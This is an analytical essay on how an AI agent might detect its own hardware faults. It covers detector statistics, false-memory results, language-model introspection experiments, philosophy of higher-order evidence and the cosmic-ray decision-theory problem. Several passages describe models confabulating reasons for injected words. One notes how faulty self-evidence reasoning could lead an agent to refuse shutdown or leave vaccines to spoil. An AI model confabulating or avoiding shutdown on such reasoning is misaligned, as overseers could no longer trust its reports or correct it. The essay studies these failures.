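A known-answer test gives the agent a problem whose correct answer is already stored. For the vaccine store, this could be a set of invented temperature readings with the right command for each. Such a test can expose a permanent hardware defect or corrupted weights. But it takes time away from useful work, and it can't detect a fault that has already passed. It also misses defects that the test doesn't trigger. Computing 1.1⁵², for example, would not have exposed Facebook's faulty core. Some of ByteDance's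 GPUs failed about once in 100 million replays, so a million replays would have only about a 1% chance of exposing such a GPU.

Another option is to check whether a result is plausible. *Revisiting Cauchy-Schwarz Norm Bounds for SDC Detection in LLM Inference* (2026) does this for matrix products. Each entry in the product combines a row of one matrix with a column of the other, and its size can't exceed the length of the row times the length of the column. For example, the row (3, 4) has length 5 and the column (5, 12) has length 13, so the entry, which is 63, must be between −65 and 65. The check would catch a bit flip that changed 63 to 10³⁸ but miss one that changed it to −63. The paper reports that this check detected faults about as well as a checksum method, with much less overhead.

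Software can also learn limits from past runs. In *Fault-Detecting Machine Learning Methods*, Wagstaff, Bornstein and colleagues at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory applied this method to programs that analyse data aboard spacecraft. They simulated bit flips in an image classifier. Checksums alone detected 72% of the flips, with a false-alarm rate of 88%. Adding learned limits raised detection to 100% and lowered the false-alarm rate to 45%. That rate is still too high for an agent to act on a single alarm.

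### How much one alarm proves

Suppose a processor has a one-in-a-million chance of a fault each hour, which is close to the rate of silent corruption in ByteDance's training jobs. Suppose also that a detector goes off in 99% of the hours with a fault and in one in 10,000 of the hours without one.

In 100 million hours there will be about 100 faults, and the detector will catch 99 of them. It will also give about 10,000 false alarms. Only 99 of roughly 10,100 alarms are real, so the chance of a fault after one alarm is about 1%:

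$$\frac{0.99\times10^{-6}}{0.99\times10^{-6}+10^{-4}\times(1-10^{-6})}\approx 0.0098.$$

If a second detector has the same error rates and its mistakes are independent of the first one's, it will go off for about 98 of the 99 real faults but only one of the 10,000 false alarms. When both detectors go off, the chance of a fault is therefore 98 in 99, or about 99%.

The starting estimate of the error rate matters just as much. At the rate Google expects in orbit, about one silent error per chip every thousand hours, one alarm from the same detector would mean a 91% chance of an error. On a GPU with a history of errors, where the chance might be 1% per hour, one alarm would mean a 99% chance. An agent therefore needs to know which device it is running on and that device's error history. Whether a given probability justifies stopping depends on what is at stake.

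The second alarm adds much less evidence of a processor fault if both detectors rely on the same data. Suppose both read an error count from one memory cell, and a flipped bit changes the count from 0 to 4,096. Both will report a faulty processor when only the count is wrong. The table shows the chance of a processor fault after two alarms, depending on how many of the first detector's false alarms come from data that also sets off the second.

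| False alarms with a shared cause | Chance of a fault after two alarms |
|---|---|
| None | 99% |
| 1% | 49% |
| 10% | 9% |
| All | 1% |

Even a small overlap removes most of the benefit. The agent would learn more from a check that uses another source, such as a known-answer test whose answers are stored on a different device.

### When the agent's records may be false

A fault can also change the records of past alarms, device history and test results. *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents* (Orseau and Ring, 2012) asks whether an agent could detect false memories even with unlimited computing power. In their model, the agent's memory is a list of its past actions and observations. This list is part of the environment, which can rewrite it at any step, but the agent's program can't change.

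An agent that always acts the same way given the same memory can check its record of past actions by working out what it would have done at each point. If a recorded action differs from that, the record is false.

Passing the check doesn't prove the record is true. The environment can let the history grow normally for a while, then delete the latest part and change the last remaining observation. The altered record still passes because the agent would have taken every action left in it. The environment can repeat this indefinitely.

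Orseau and Ring then give the agent a reliable clock, so that it knows how many entries the list should have. They compare three agents:

- **A prediction-seeking agent** tries to predict its next observation correctly.
- **A reinforcement-learning agent** tries to collect as much reward as possible.
- **A knowledge-seeking agent** chooses actions that rule out as many theories of its environment as possible.

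They argue that some environments can deceive the prediction-seeking and reinforcement-learning agents an unlimited number of times. In those environments, the agents eventually become predictable, so the environment can write a false history containing exactly the actions they would have taken.

An environment can deceive the knowledge-seeking agent only a finite number of times, because it can't keep predicting what the agent will do. If it could, there would be some action the agent never took, so the agent would never distinguish between two theories that disagreed only about the result of that action. But earlier work showed that this agent eventually does distinguish between such theories. Orseau and Ring offer these results as arguments rather than full proofs. They also acknowledge that they haven't ruled out a simple rule by which the environment could turn a true history into a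 false but consistent one.

These results concern the worst case, in which the environment can write whatever will fool the agent. A random bit flip is much less likely to produce a consistent false history, so the check should work better against hardware faults. The check would still miss a change in a stored temperature from 5.0 to 5.1 °C if the agent would have done the same thing at both values.

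The check also can't show what went wrong. The vaccine store's log might contain a command to cool room four to −5 °C that the agent concludes it would never have sent. The log may be false, the agent may have malfunctioned and sent the command, or its goal may have changed since. Orseau and Ring note that if the agent's program could change too, the agent could no longer assume that its past self would have acted as it would now.

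Agents that act randomly are harder to check, but Orseau and Ring show that randomness is sometimes necessary. In their example, the environment keeps resetting the agent's memory to the same state and rewards the agent only for doing something different from last time. An agent without randomness repeats the same action forever and gets nothing, while one that tosses a coin to choose between two actions gets the reward half the time. Most language-model agents also choose some of their words randomly. They could estimate how likely a recorded action was, but could rule out having taken it only if they had also saved the random numbers they used.

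### Whether language models notice changes inside themselves

A language model might also notice directly that something in its computation is wrong. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, ran the best-known experiments on this question in 2025. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) describes how the experimenters recorded a model's activations when it was about to discuss a particular word, such as "bread". They subtracted the average activations for other words, which left a list of numbers that represented the concept of bread, and added this list to the model's activations in an unrelated conversation. They told the model that they might inject a thought and asked whether it detected one.

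A trial counted as a success only if the model said yes before the concept word appeared in its answer and then identified the concept. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. The standard Claude models gave no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection. Injecting a concept didn't make Opus 4.1 more likely to answer yes to unrelated questions.

Injecting a concept shifts many activations together in a direction that already represents something in the model, while the hardware performs every calculation correctly. A hardware fault, by contrast, may change a single number or scatter errors across many, and it may also damage the computation the model would need to detect the problem.

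Two of Lindsey's other results suggest that models would notice faults less often than injected concepts. When he injected random numbers instead of a concept, Opus 4.1 noticed in only 9 of 100 trials, even though the injection was four times as strong as usual. In the other test, he injected concepts without explaining the experiment, just as an agent would get no warning before a hardware fault. When he asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, 2 of 50 answers suggested that it had noticed.

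Another experiment tested something closer to corrupted self-knowledge. Lindsey put an out-of-place word into the model's answer and asked whether the model had meant to say it. Normally the model said the word was an accident. But if he had also injected the matching concept into its earlier activations, the model often said it had intended the word and made up a reason. An agent with a corrupted key-value cache might defend a wrong command in the same way.

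Other researchers have found similar abilities in openly available models. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reports that Google's Gemma3-27B detected 10.8% of injections at one setting, with no false alarms. Weakening the model's tendency to refuse requests raised detection to 63.8% and false alarms to 7.3%. Gemma lacked this ability before it was trained as an assistant, when it claimed to detect an injection about 40% of the time whether or not there was one.

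Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, tested whether two larger models could detect 821 injected concepts. Depending on the layer, Qwen3-235B detected between 3.6% and 53.9% of injections, counting only its coherent answers, and gave no false alarms in 30 trials. But it often couldn't identify the concept, and about three-quarters of its wrong guesses were "apple". At one setting, injections also made it claim 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands. Lederman and Mahowald still think the model was detecting something, because it said yes more often when they asked about injected thoughts.

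Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, are more sceptical. They added trials in which they told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept, without changing its activations. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B often reported these prompts as injections, and still couldn't reliably tell the two apart when offered both as answers. The models may only have noticed that something was unusual. That could still be useful to an agent with a hardware fault, but strange inputs would cause false alarms.

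Random noise resembles a hardware fault more closely than a concept does. *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations* (Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues, 2026) either added random numbers to the activations for one sentence or set some of them to zero. All eight models could easily identify the affected sentence, often with perfect accuracy. But *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) altered various internal parts of eight models and asked whether their computation had changed, and none answered better than chance. The difference in questions may explain much of the difference in results, since picking out the affected sentence is easier than judging whether anything has changed at all.

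Models may also register a change without reporting it. *Sleight of Word Benchmark* (2026) altered the output of 19 models while they were writing. The text that followed was less predictable to all 19, but almost none reported tampering. When they mentioned the odd word, they attributed it to a typo, a joke or a user mistake. *Latent Introspection* (2026) likewise found internal signs of detection that faded in the models' final layers. Software that reads these internal signals directly might therefore work better than asking the model.

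Training can improve a model's reports, too. In *Steering Awareness* (2025), trained models detected up to 95.5% of injected concepts they hadn't seen in training, with no false alarms. However, they detected new kinds of injection less well when these were less similar to the training examples, and hardware faults might not resemble those examples at all. The models were also more easily influenced by injections after training than before, so noticing a change did not help them resist it.

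For now, a model's own report is weak evidence of a fault. A model that raises no false alarms in 100 trials could still have a false-alarm rate of up to about 3%. If a model detected 20% of faults and had a 3% false-alarm rate, its report would raise the probability of a fault from one in a million to only about seven in a million. With a false-alarm rate of one in 10,000, the probability would still be only 0.2%.

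Models may be more useful for inspecting other copies of themselves. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026), a model with 27 billion weights used software tools to examine a copy in which the experimenters had corrupted a block of weights. It calculated the ratio of the largest weight to the typical weight in each of many matrices. The ratio was about ten times higher in the corrupted matrix than in any other, and the model found and repaired the damage. Smaller models in the same family failed.

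## How far a possibly faulty reasoner can trust its own conclusions

An alarm gives an agent a probability that something inside it is broken, but the agent must still decide how far to trust its existing conclusions. Philosophers have studied this problem mostly through human examples, and the best known is about a pilot.

### The pilot and the fuel calculation

*Lucky to be rational* (Elga, 2008) describes a pilot who does some tricky calculations and becomes confident that she has enough fuel to reach Hawaii. She then notices that she is flying high enough to risk hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen that impairs judgment. Hypoxia gives little warning, and a pilot who has it may feel more confident than usual. AVweb's *Every Breath You Take* quotes a pilot who recovered from hypoxia. He first realised something was wrong with him at 21,000 feet, when the autopilot shut off and he couldn't work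 out how to find and reset the switches.

Elga argues that the pilot should become much less confident in her calculation, even if the thin air has not affected her and every step was correct. In *An Accuracy Based Approach to Higher Order Evidence*, Schoenfield (2018) adds numbers to the case. The instrument readings make one answer 99% likely, and the pilot correctly works out that this answer is "enough fuel". She also knows that pilots at this altitude get such calculations right only half the time. How confident should she now be that the fuel will last?

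The altitude is higher-order evidence because it bears on the pilot's reasoning, not on the fuel tank. With ordinary evidence against a belief, a person can give up the belief and still see that it was reasonable, as when someone who believes a wall is red learns that a red light is shining on it. The pilot can't be sure her answer was ever reasonable, because she now doubts whether the readings supported it. The effect of higher-order evidence also depends on whose reasoning it concerns. A colleague on the ground who knows the readings and the altitude has no reason to doubt his own calculation.

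Christensen (2010), in *Higher-Order Evidence*, gives an example where the original reasons are conclusive. A volunteer learns that all bulls are fierce and that Ferdinand is not a fierce bull, and correctly concludes that Ferdinand is not a bull. The experimenters then tell him that his coffee contained a drug that makes 80% of people get such puzzles wrong almost every time, even though they feel normal.

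Christensen thinks the volunteer should become much less confident, even if he is one of the 20% who are immune. To do so, an immune volunteer has to set aside reasons that he still has and that prove his answer. Otherwise he could argue that his answer is right, that the drug makes people answer wrongly, and that he must therefore be immune. Someone affected by the drug could make the same argument for an absurd answer.

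### Lowering confidence to match reliability

Christensen and Elga both think that people in this position should adjust their confidence to their reliability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Evidence* (2022) gives a version from the philosopher Roger White, called the Calibration Rule. In symbols,

$$\mathrm{Cr}(p) = r,$$

where $\mathrm{Cr}(p)$ is a person's confidence in their conclusion $p$, and $r$ is the probability that the conclusion is right, estimated without using the reasoning that led to it.

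Suppose there is an 80% chance that the pilot is hypoxic. If she is, her calculation has a 50% chance of being right, and otherwise it has a 99% chance. Then

$$r = 0.8\times 0.5 + 0.2\times 0.99 \approx 0.60,$$

so her confidence should fall from 99% to 60%.

The ban on using the original reasoning is essential. Schoenfield (2015), in *A Dilemma for Calibrationism*, imagines a cocky pilot who accepts that people at her altitude are right only half the time. She replies that she has done the calculation and there is enough fuel, so this must be one of the times when she is right. If the rule allowed this reply, her confidence would never have to fall.

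Schoenfield's 2018 paper may give the best argument for the rule. She distinguishes between the results of carrying out a plan perfectly and those of merely adopting it. A holiday on the moon would be more exciting than a camping trip, but someone who planned a moon holiday would probably end up with no holiday at all. Plans about what to believe can fail in the same way.

A common measure of accuracy for comparing such plans is 1 minus the square of the difference between confidence in a claim and its truth value, which is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. Confidence of 99% scores 0.9999 if the claim is true and 0.0199 if it is false. The table gives the average scores for two plans.

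| Plan | If the pilot carries it out perfectly | If her calculations are right half the time |
|---|---|---|
| Be 99% confident in what the readings support | 0.99 | 0.51 |
| Be 50% confident in each answer | 0.75 | 0.75 |

A pilot who plans to believe what the readings support will actually believe what she calculates from them. If she is wrong half the time, she would do better to plan on 50% confidence. More generally, if she is right with probability $r$ and plans to have confidence $x$ in her conclusion, her expected score is

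$$r\left(1-(1-x)^2\right)+(1-r)\left(1-x^2\right),$$

which is highest when $x=r$. With $r$ at 60%, planning on 60% confidence scores 0.76 and planning on 99% scores 0.61. Schoenfield shows that the same result holds for every "strictly proper" measure, meaning one on which any set of probabilities has a better expected score, judged by those same probabilities, than any alternative. Isaacs and Russell (2022), in *Updating Without Evidence*, start from a similar point: someone who plans to be certain of every truth will probably end up certain of some falsehoods.

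Schoenfield had earlier raised the serious objection that the rule makes rationality too easy to achieve. If the 60% applies to whatever the pilot concluded, the readings no longer matter, and a pilot who got the calculation wrong would be just as rational as one who got it right. The 60% could instead apply to whatever the readings support. But then a pilot who wrongly concluded that she had enough fuel should be 60% confident that she didn't, which seems bizarre. Schoenfield rejected both versions as they stood.

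The philosopher Tom Kelly had made a similar objection in 2010. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Christensen replied that someone who got every step right is still more rational than someone who made a mistake and then lowered their confidence. This seems a reasonable way to judge the two pilots afterwards. But a pilot in flight can use only the first version, because she can judge what the readings support only through her own reasoning.

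### Keeping to the original evidence

Other philosophers think that the pilot should stay at 99%. Their argument is clearest if the readings logically guarantee that she has enough fuel. Learning the altitude adds to her evidence and takes nothing away, so her total evidence still guarantees that she has enough. If rationality requires people to believe what their evidence guarantees, it requires her to believe that she has enough fuel. If it also required her to lower her confidence, it would require her to violate one of its own requirements.

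Maria Lasonen-Aarnio developed this argument in 2014, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out her objections to the obvious workarounds. One workaround is to add an exception to the rule about following evidence, for people who have reason to doubt themselves, but they can also have reason to doubt that they are applying the exception correctly. Another is to rank the rules so that the one about self-doubt comes first, but people can have reason to doubt the ranking too. A third is a single enormous rule that specifies the right response to every possible situation. Lasonen-Aarnio objects that nobody could grasp such a rule, and that it would have to be immune to doubt, in which case we might as well treat the simple rule about following the evidence as immune instead.

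Christensen accepts that the requirements conflict, and compares this to a moral conflict between keeping a promise and relieving someone's suffering. Relieving the suffering may be best overall, but the promise still matters. Similarly, he thinks the pilot's best response is to lower her confidence, even though this falls short of an ideal. He calls evidence that puts people in this position "rationally toxic".

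The strictest defenders of the original evidence say the pilot should also remain confident that her reasoning was sound. This looks dogmatic, and flying a plane full of passengers to Hawaii on that basis would be reckless. The advice is also useless to a pilot who has made a mistake, because she will think she is following it. Declan Smithies defends this view for ideally rational thinkers but accepts that ordinary people can't live up to it.

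### Letting belief and self-assessment come apart

Lasonen-Aarnio and several others hold a less strict view, on which the pilot can be confident that she has enough fuel while believing that the readings probably don't support that conclusion. She bases her belief about the fuel on the readings and her belief about her reasoning on the altitude. Philosophers call this mismatch epistemic akrasia. In *Respecting All The Evidence*, Sliwa and Horowitz say that taking both kinds of evidence at face value leads to a seemingly irrational incoherence.

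Sophie Horowitz's main objection is that the pilot could use such beliefs to prove her own reliability. Suppose she does ten fuel calculations at high altitude and believes each result. She can then compare each calculation with what she believes about the fuel, without measuring it after any of the flights, and count ten successes out of ten. Someone guessing would get all ten right only about once in a thousand tries, so she concludes that the altitude never affected her.

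Horowitz also argues that the view permits irrational actions. The pilot would bet her life on reaching Hawaii while believing that her grounds for the bet were probably bad.

However, a mismatch is sometimes reasonable. Suppose someone glances at a clock with no minute marks, and the hand is at 20 minutes past. She should be most confident that it is at 20 and a little less confident that it is at 19 or 21. But if it is at 19 or 21, she should be less confident in 20 than she is. So she knows that her confidence in 20 may be too high and can't be too low, yet on this account it is exactly what it should be. Horowitz and Elga both accept mismatches like this one, where people can predict that what is rational to believe will differ from what is true. The pilot's case is different because the answer the readings support is normally a good guide to how much fuel is in the tank.

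In later work, Lasonen-Aarnio distinguishes between a belief and the habit behind it. The pilot's belief may be the right response to her evidence, but ignoring signs of hypoxia is a bad habit that will often mislead her. This view is close to Schoenfield's argument about plans. The two still disagree about which belief is rational, but both give pilots a reason to train themselves to take hypoxia seriously.

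### Noise, bias and a damaged self-estimate

The Calibration Rule is the most useful of these positions for someone who has to act, but how well it works depends on the kind of fault.

The rule works best for random errors that occur at a known rate. If the pilot is right 60% of the time whichever answer is correct, and both answers were equally likely to begin with, she should be 60% confident in her conclusion. If she repeats the calculation and gets the same answer, her confidence should rise to 69%, provided the errors are independent. The rule covers mistakes in gathering evidence as well as mistakes in reasoning. *Higher-Order Evidence and Calibrationism* (Ye) gives the example of someone who may reason well from the evidence they have but gathers it badly, and so is likely to reach a wrong diagnosis.

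When a reasoner has a systematic bias, its average success rate can be misleading. Suppose that half of all flights have enough fuel, and that hypoxic pilots always recognise when there is enough but miss four out of five shortages. Out of 100 flights, they say "enough" 90 times, 40 of them wrongly, and correctly say "not enough" 10 times. They are right 60% of the time overall, but "enough" is right only 56% of the time and "not enough" is always right. If 95% of flights had enough fuel, "enough" would be right 96% of the time. The pilot therefore needs to know how reliable her particular conclusion is, given how common shortages are.

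Knowing about a bias can be more useful than knowing about random noise. A person who is correct only 20% of the time on yes-or-no questions can reverse every answer and be correct 80% of the time. This stops working if the bias also affects the correction. Christensen discusses a navigator, from a paper by Andy Egan and Elga, who is reliably wrong about which way to turn in difficult places, even when he tries to compensate. The sensible response is to suspend judgment. But suppose he also knows that whenever he suspends judgment, the correct way is left. He then has no stable position, because he should expect the correct way to be right if he believes "left", and left if he believes "right" or suspends judgment.

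The rule helps least when the fault also damages the estimate of reliability. Elga and Schoenfield both exclude this possibility in footnotes by assuming that hypoxia leaves the pilot able to respond properly to the news that she may be hypoxic. Real hypoxia may violate this assumption, since it can make people feel more capable than usual. Suppose the pilot is right 60% of the time but estimates her reliability at 95%. If she follows the rule with that estimate, she scores 0.64 on the accuracy measure above, barely better than the 0.61 she would score by ignoring the altitude and well below the 0.76 she would get with an accurate estimate.

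A fault could also change a person's standards for good reasoning, and checking the reasoning against those standards would then not reveal the fault. Elga discusses twins whose parents tossed a coin to decide which treatment each would receive as an infant. One treatment makes arguments for God seem more persuasive, and the other has the opposite effect. Elga argues that if the believing twin's views are consistent with her own standards, she can keep them even after learning about the coin toss. Otherwise, he says, no reasonable person could learn that chance had shaped their way of judging. But his argument may not extend to someone whose standards changed because of a brain injury, since an injury is more likely to worsen a person's judgment than improve it, which is an independent reason for doubt.

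### The regress of self-correction

If the pilot must correct for her own unreliability, she has to do it with the same brain that may be short of oxygen. This leads to a regress:

1. The pilot has reason to doubt every conclusion she reaches at this altitude.
2. Before she relies on a doubtful conclusion, she should correct for the doubt.
3. The correction is another conclusion that she reaches at this altitude.
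4. She must therefore correct the correction, then correct that, and so on forever.
5. So she can never rely on any conclusion, including the conclusion that she should be less confident.

*Recent Work on Higher-Order Evidence* connects worries about human fallibility with both ancient and modern scepticism.

In the numerical version of the regress, an endless series of corrections doesn't have to remove all the pilot's confidence. If each round of correction has a new 10% chance of being worthless, her 60% confidence falls towards 50%, reaching 53.5% after ten rounds. But if that chance shrinks to 1% in the second round, 0.1% in the third, and so on, her confidence never falls below 58.9%.

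Most of the pilot's later doubts repeat earlier ones. Her 60% already accounts for the 80% chance that she is hypoxic, so lowering it again for hypoxia in every round would count the same doubt many times.

This doesn't help if the pilot gets the calculation wrong. A hypoxic pilot might conclude that she is 95% reliable and see no need for further correction. There are several replies to this harder version of the regress.

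### Possible ways out

One reply is that the pilot doesn't have reason to doubt everything. Elga points out that arguments for general scepticism move from "I have no independent reason to think I avoided error" to "I can't reasonably be confident that I did". He doesn't claim to know how to block that step. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Katia Vavova and Christensen think people should lower their confidence only to the extent that they have good independent reason to think they are mistaken, and that merely lacking independent proof of their reliability isn't enough.

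A reasoner has to trust some things in order to doubt others. The pilot has good reason to doubt her fuel calculation, but that reason depends on trusting the altimeter and what she knows about hypoxia. Elga makes a similar point about morality. If people set aside all their moral beliefs, they won't have enough left to judge whether those beliefs were reliable.

The pilot can also ask a colleague on the ground, who can give the fuel readings their full weight because the evidence about hypoxia applies only to her. Christensen recommends seeking this kind of check routinely, as when an engineer asks a colleague to look over a bridge design. The pilot still has to hear, understand and accept the answer, but this is much easier than redoing the calculation. The check won't work if hypoxia makes her so confident that she ignores her colleague.

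The pilot could also decide before take-off, while she is thinking clearly, to treat any fuel calculation she makes above a certain altitude as a guess and head for the nearest airfield. In the air, she would only have to read the altimeter and remember the policy. Schoenfield's argument supports setting a policy in advance, because it compares plans by their likely results before anyone has to carry them out.

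The pilot might later doubt the policy itself. A general rule for handling self-doubt can undermine itself if it also applies to itself. Someone with reason to doubt the rule stops following it, loses the reason for doubting it, starts following it again, and so on. Elga would exempt the most basic rules from doubt. Christensen thinks people should keep following a correct rule even when they have reason to doubt it, although this means accepting some mismatch between what they believe and what they think is rational.

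A policy also depends on memory. Christensen imagines a drug that distorts people's memories of how confident they used to be. Anyone who learns they may have taken it can no longer rely on even vivid memories of their earlier conclusions, whether or not the drug had any effect. A pilot with similar evidence about her memory could doubt what she decided before take-off, and the same problem could affect a machine's rule to shut itself down.

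Finally, one can accept that a person who doubts everything has no reason to do anything in particular. Heading for the nearest airfield seems cautious only because the pilot still trusts her beliefs about where it is and whether she can land there. If she thinks stopping and carrying on are equally likely to be the safer option, and the stakes are the same either way, the two have equal expected value, so total self-doubt doesn't favor either.

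Some philosophers conclude that total self-doubt can't be rational, since the reasoning that leads to it would also be in doubt. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that doubt comes in degrees, and that if the most extreme doubt is impossible, it is unclear what to say about slightly weaker doubts.

Joshua Schechter suggests that people with limited abilities may stop checking themselves once they have done what they can. The pilot could then act on the beliefs she has least reason to doubt. She may not trust her fuel calculation, but she can probably still read an altimeter and call ground control.

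## When an action would itself be a sign of malfunction

The pilot learns about her condition from an altimeter, and its reading doesn't depend on what she decides to do. An agent can also learn about its condition from its own behaviour. If the vaccine store's agent has never switched off the cooling in a room and is now about to, that is some evidence that it has malfunctioned. It is less clear whether the agent should count this evidence against the action while it is still choosing. An agent that does so may keep rejecting its best option because choosing it would suggest a fault the agent doesn't have.

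### The cosmic ray problem

The standard example came from a technical problem with EDT, which values an action by what the agent would expect if it learned that it had taken that action. If an agent knows its own program well enough to be certain that it will choose option A, then option B has probability zero, and calculating what to expect given B means dividing zero by zero. An obvious reply is that no physical agent can be completely certain, since a cosmic ray could always strike its circuits and make it choose B.

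*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) argues that this reply doesn't help much. It describes an agent that is almost certain to take a poor option and will take the best one only if cosmic rays hit it. If this agent learned that it had taken the best option, it would conclude that the rays had damaged it and pay a large sum to be reset. Under EDT, that payment lowers the expected utility of the best option, so the poor option can rank higher.

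Yudkowsky and Soares describe a similar case with dollar amounts. An agent called Eve can take either \$1 or \$100. There is a tiny chance that a cosmic ray will make her do the opposite of what she would otherwise have done, and if she learns that this has happened, she has to pay \$1,000 for a hospital check-up. Eve follows EDT and almost always takes the \$1, because taking the \$100 would be evidence that a ray had changed her action. She takes the \$100 only when a ray makes her do so, and she then loses \$900 overall.

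How sure of herself does Eve have to be for this to happen? Let $p$ be the chance of a ray that reverses her choice, and $s$ the probability she gives to intending to take \$1. She can end up with \$100 in two ways: she intends to take \$1 and a ray reverses it, or she intends to take \$100 and no ray strikes. So

$$P(\text{ray}\mid\text{takes }100)=\frac{ps}{ps+(1-p)(1-s)}.$$

By the same reasoning,

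$$P(\text{ray}\mid\text{takes }1)=\frac{p(1-s)}{p(1-s)+(1-p)s}.$$

Eve values each option at the money she takes minus \$1,000 times the chance of a ray given that choice. She therefore takes \$1 when the chance of a ray given that she takes \$100 exceeds the chance given that she takes \$1 by more than 0.099, which is the \$99 difference divided by \$1,000. The table shows what happens when $p$ is one in a billion.

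| Eve's probability of intending to take \$100 | Chance of a ray if she takes \$100 | Value of taking \$100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 1 in a billion | \$100 |
| 1 in a million | 0.1% | \$99 |
| 1 in 100 million | 9.1% | \$9.09 |
| 1 in a billion | 50% | −\$400 |
| 0 | 100% | −\$900 |

Taking \$1 is worth about \$1 in every row. Eve switches to it when her probability of intending to take \$100 falls below about 9 in a billion. An agent that was 99% sure of taking \$1 would still take the \$100.

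This makes the problem look less worrying for very rare faults, since few agents could be that sure of anything about themselves. But the required certainty falls as faults become more common. On a defective chip that reversed one choice in a hundred, Eve would take \$1 if she were 92% sure that she would intend to take it.

### Expectations that make themselves true

Suppose one version of Eve always intends to take \$100 and another always intends to take \$1. If a ray strikes the first, she gets \$1 and pays for the check-up. If it strikes the second, she gets \$100 and pays for the check-up. Their average results are

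$$100(1-p)+(1-1000)p=100-1099p$$

for the first and

$$1(1-p)+(100-1000)p=1-901p$$

for the second. Intending to take \$100 is better whenever $p$ is below one half. With a one-in-a-billion chance of a ray, the Eve who intends to take \$1 gives up almost exactly \$99 every time.

Yet none of her beliefs is false. She thinks that whenever she takes \$100, a ray has struck her, and as Yudkowsky and Soares point out, she is right, because she never takes it for any other reason. Keeping careful records won't help her, because every log entry that shows \$100 also shows a \$1,000 charge.

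The opposite expectation is just as stable. If Eve is sure that she will intend to take \$100, then taking \$1 would be a sign of a ray and would leave her with a net loss of \$999, so she takes \$100. Two copies of Eve with the same program, goal and hardware could therefore behave differently for as long as they run, each with accurate beliefs about itself.

Corrupted self-knowledge could move an agent from the good expectation to the bad one. Suppose an agent usually takes \$100, but a bit flip changes its stored estimate of how often it does so to zero. It now regards taking the \$100 as a sign of damage, so it takes \$1 instead. Its log accurately records each of these choices, which adds evidence for the corrupted estimate. If the agent later recalculates the estimate from recent entries, it will get roughly the same answer, because the estimate was false when the bit flipped but now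 matches the agent's behaviour.

*Metatickles and Death in Damascus* (2023) discusses a problem in which expectations undermine themselves instead. Tereza dies if she is in the same place as Death, and in the usual version Death has predicted where she will go. Expecting to go to one city gives her a reason to go to another, so she can't settle on any expectation. Eve can settle on either of two expectations, and EDT gives her no reason to switch from the worse one to the better one.

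Demski and Garrabrant give a version without money, in which someone is confident that they almost always take the left path. A cosmic ray could make them go right, but they would then be insane, which would have many other bad consequences. If they go left only because of this reasoning, the reasoning has gone wrong.

Suppose the agent in the vaccine store has never moved stock out of a room. One night the cooling in room four starts to fail, and moving the stock would save it. If the agent reasons that only a damaged version of itself would move stock, and that a damaged agent would probably ruin the stock, it leaves the vaccines to spoil and its record of never moving stock continues. The same reasoning could stop an agent from shutting itself down, if it took shutting down as evidence that it was broken.

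### How CDT and FDT handle the problem

Agents that follow CDT or FDT take the \$100. Under CDT, Eve imagines setting her action directly, which can't affect whether a ray has struck. The chance of a ray is $p$ either way, so the expected cost of the check-up is the same for both options and taking the \$100 is better by \$99. If someone warned a CDT agent that it takes the \$100 only when a ray has struck, it would still take the \$100, which would make the warning false.

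Under FDT, Eve would imagine setting the output of her decision procedure. The ray acts on that output afterwards, so the calculation is the same as the comparison of the two Eves above. CDT and FDT give different results only when rays reverse more than half of all choices. An FDT agent would then choose \$1, expecting to end up with \$100.

Under either theory, an agent sets the correlation aside only while it compares its options. It can still learn from its own odd behaviour afterwards. If it finds that it has taken \$100 after choosing \$1, it can conclude that something went wrong and get the check-up. To do this, it needs a reliable record of what it chose, stored before it acted.

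CDT also needs a causal model in which the agent's action is a single event that the agent can imagine changing. Soares and Fallenstein point out that a real action comes from many transistors. They imagine an agent that might overheat, and some of its actions take more computation than others. A model that treats the action as a single event leaves out the transistors, so it isn't clear how the agent would take the heat into account. An agent deciding whether a long calculation on a worn-out chip is worth the extra risk of an error has the same problem.

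### Where the fault strikes

*Functional Decision Theory* doesn't explain what it means for a ray to make Eve do the opposite of what she would have done. *Decisions are not about changing the world*, a blog post that works through the paper's problems, interprets this as a slip, in which Eve tries to take one amount, finds that she has taken the other, and realises that a ray must have struck her. The post assumes that a slip is equally likely whichever amount she tries to take. It concludes that she should try to take \$100 as long as the chance of a ray is under 50%.

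On this reading, EDT also gives the right answer, provided that Eve applies it to what she tries to do. Trying to take \$100 is no evidence of a ray, because the ray strikes later. But this depends on the post's assumption that the ray leaves her decision intact. A ray could also disturb the reasoning behind it. If Eve were sure that she would try to take \$100 only if this had happened, trying would be evidence of a ray, and EDT would again lead her to avoid the \$100.

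A hardware fault can change an AI agent's decision, for example by flipping a bit in an activation. A fault can also occur after the agent has made a sound decision, as when a flipped bit changes the command it sends to a refrigeration system.

The location of the fault also matters for the tickle defence, the best-known defence of EDT, which Ellery Eells developed in the 1980s. In the smoking lesion problem, someone who notices the urge to smoke (the "tickle") already has whatever evidence of the lesion the urge provides. Smoking would give them no further evidence, so they might as well smoke.

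Yudkowsky and Soares accept this defence for the smoking lesion and recommend that philosophers abandon the problem, because it asks people to choose without knowing their own desires and assumes a correlation that wouldn't exist among EDT agents, none of whom would smoke. Eve's problem is harder to dismiss on those grounds, since the correlation is real and her own choices maintain it.

Whether the tickle defence helps Eve depends on what the ray changes. Suppose it changes her desires, and she can notice an unusual urge to take \$100. The urge itself is then evidence that the ray has struck. If she feels it, she will owe \$1,000 whatever she does next, so she should at least take the larger amount. If she doesn't feel it, she has good evidence that no ray has struck, and taking the \$100 wouldn't weaken that evidence, so she should take it in that case too.

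If the ray strikes after Eve has made up her mind, self-knowledge makes things worse. She knows she intends to take \$1, so only a ray could leave her with \$100. The more certain she is of her intention, the more strongly ending up with \$100 suggests that a ray struck her. The last row of the table shows the case of perfect self-knowledge.

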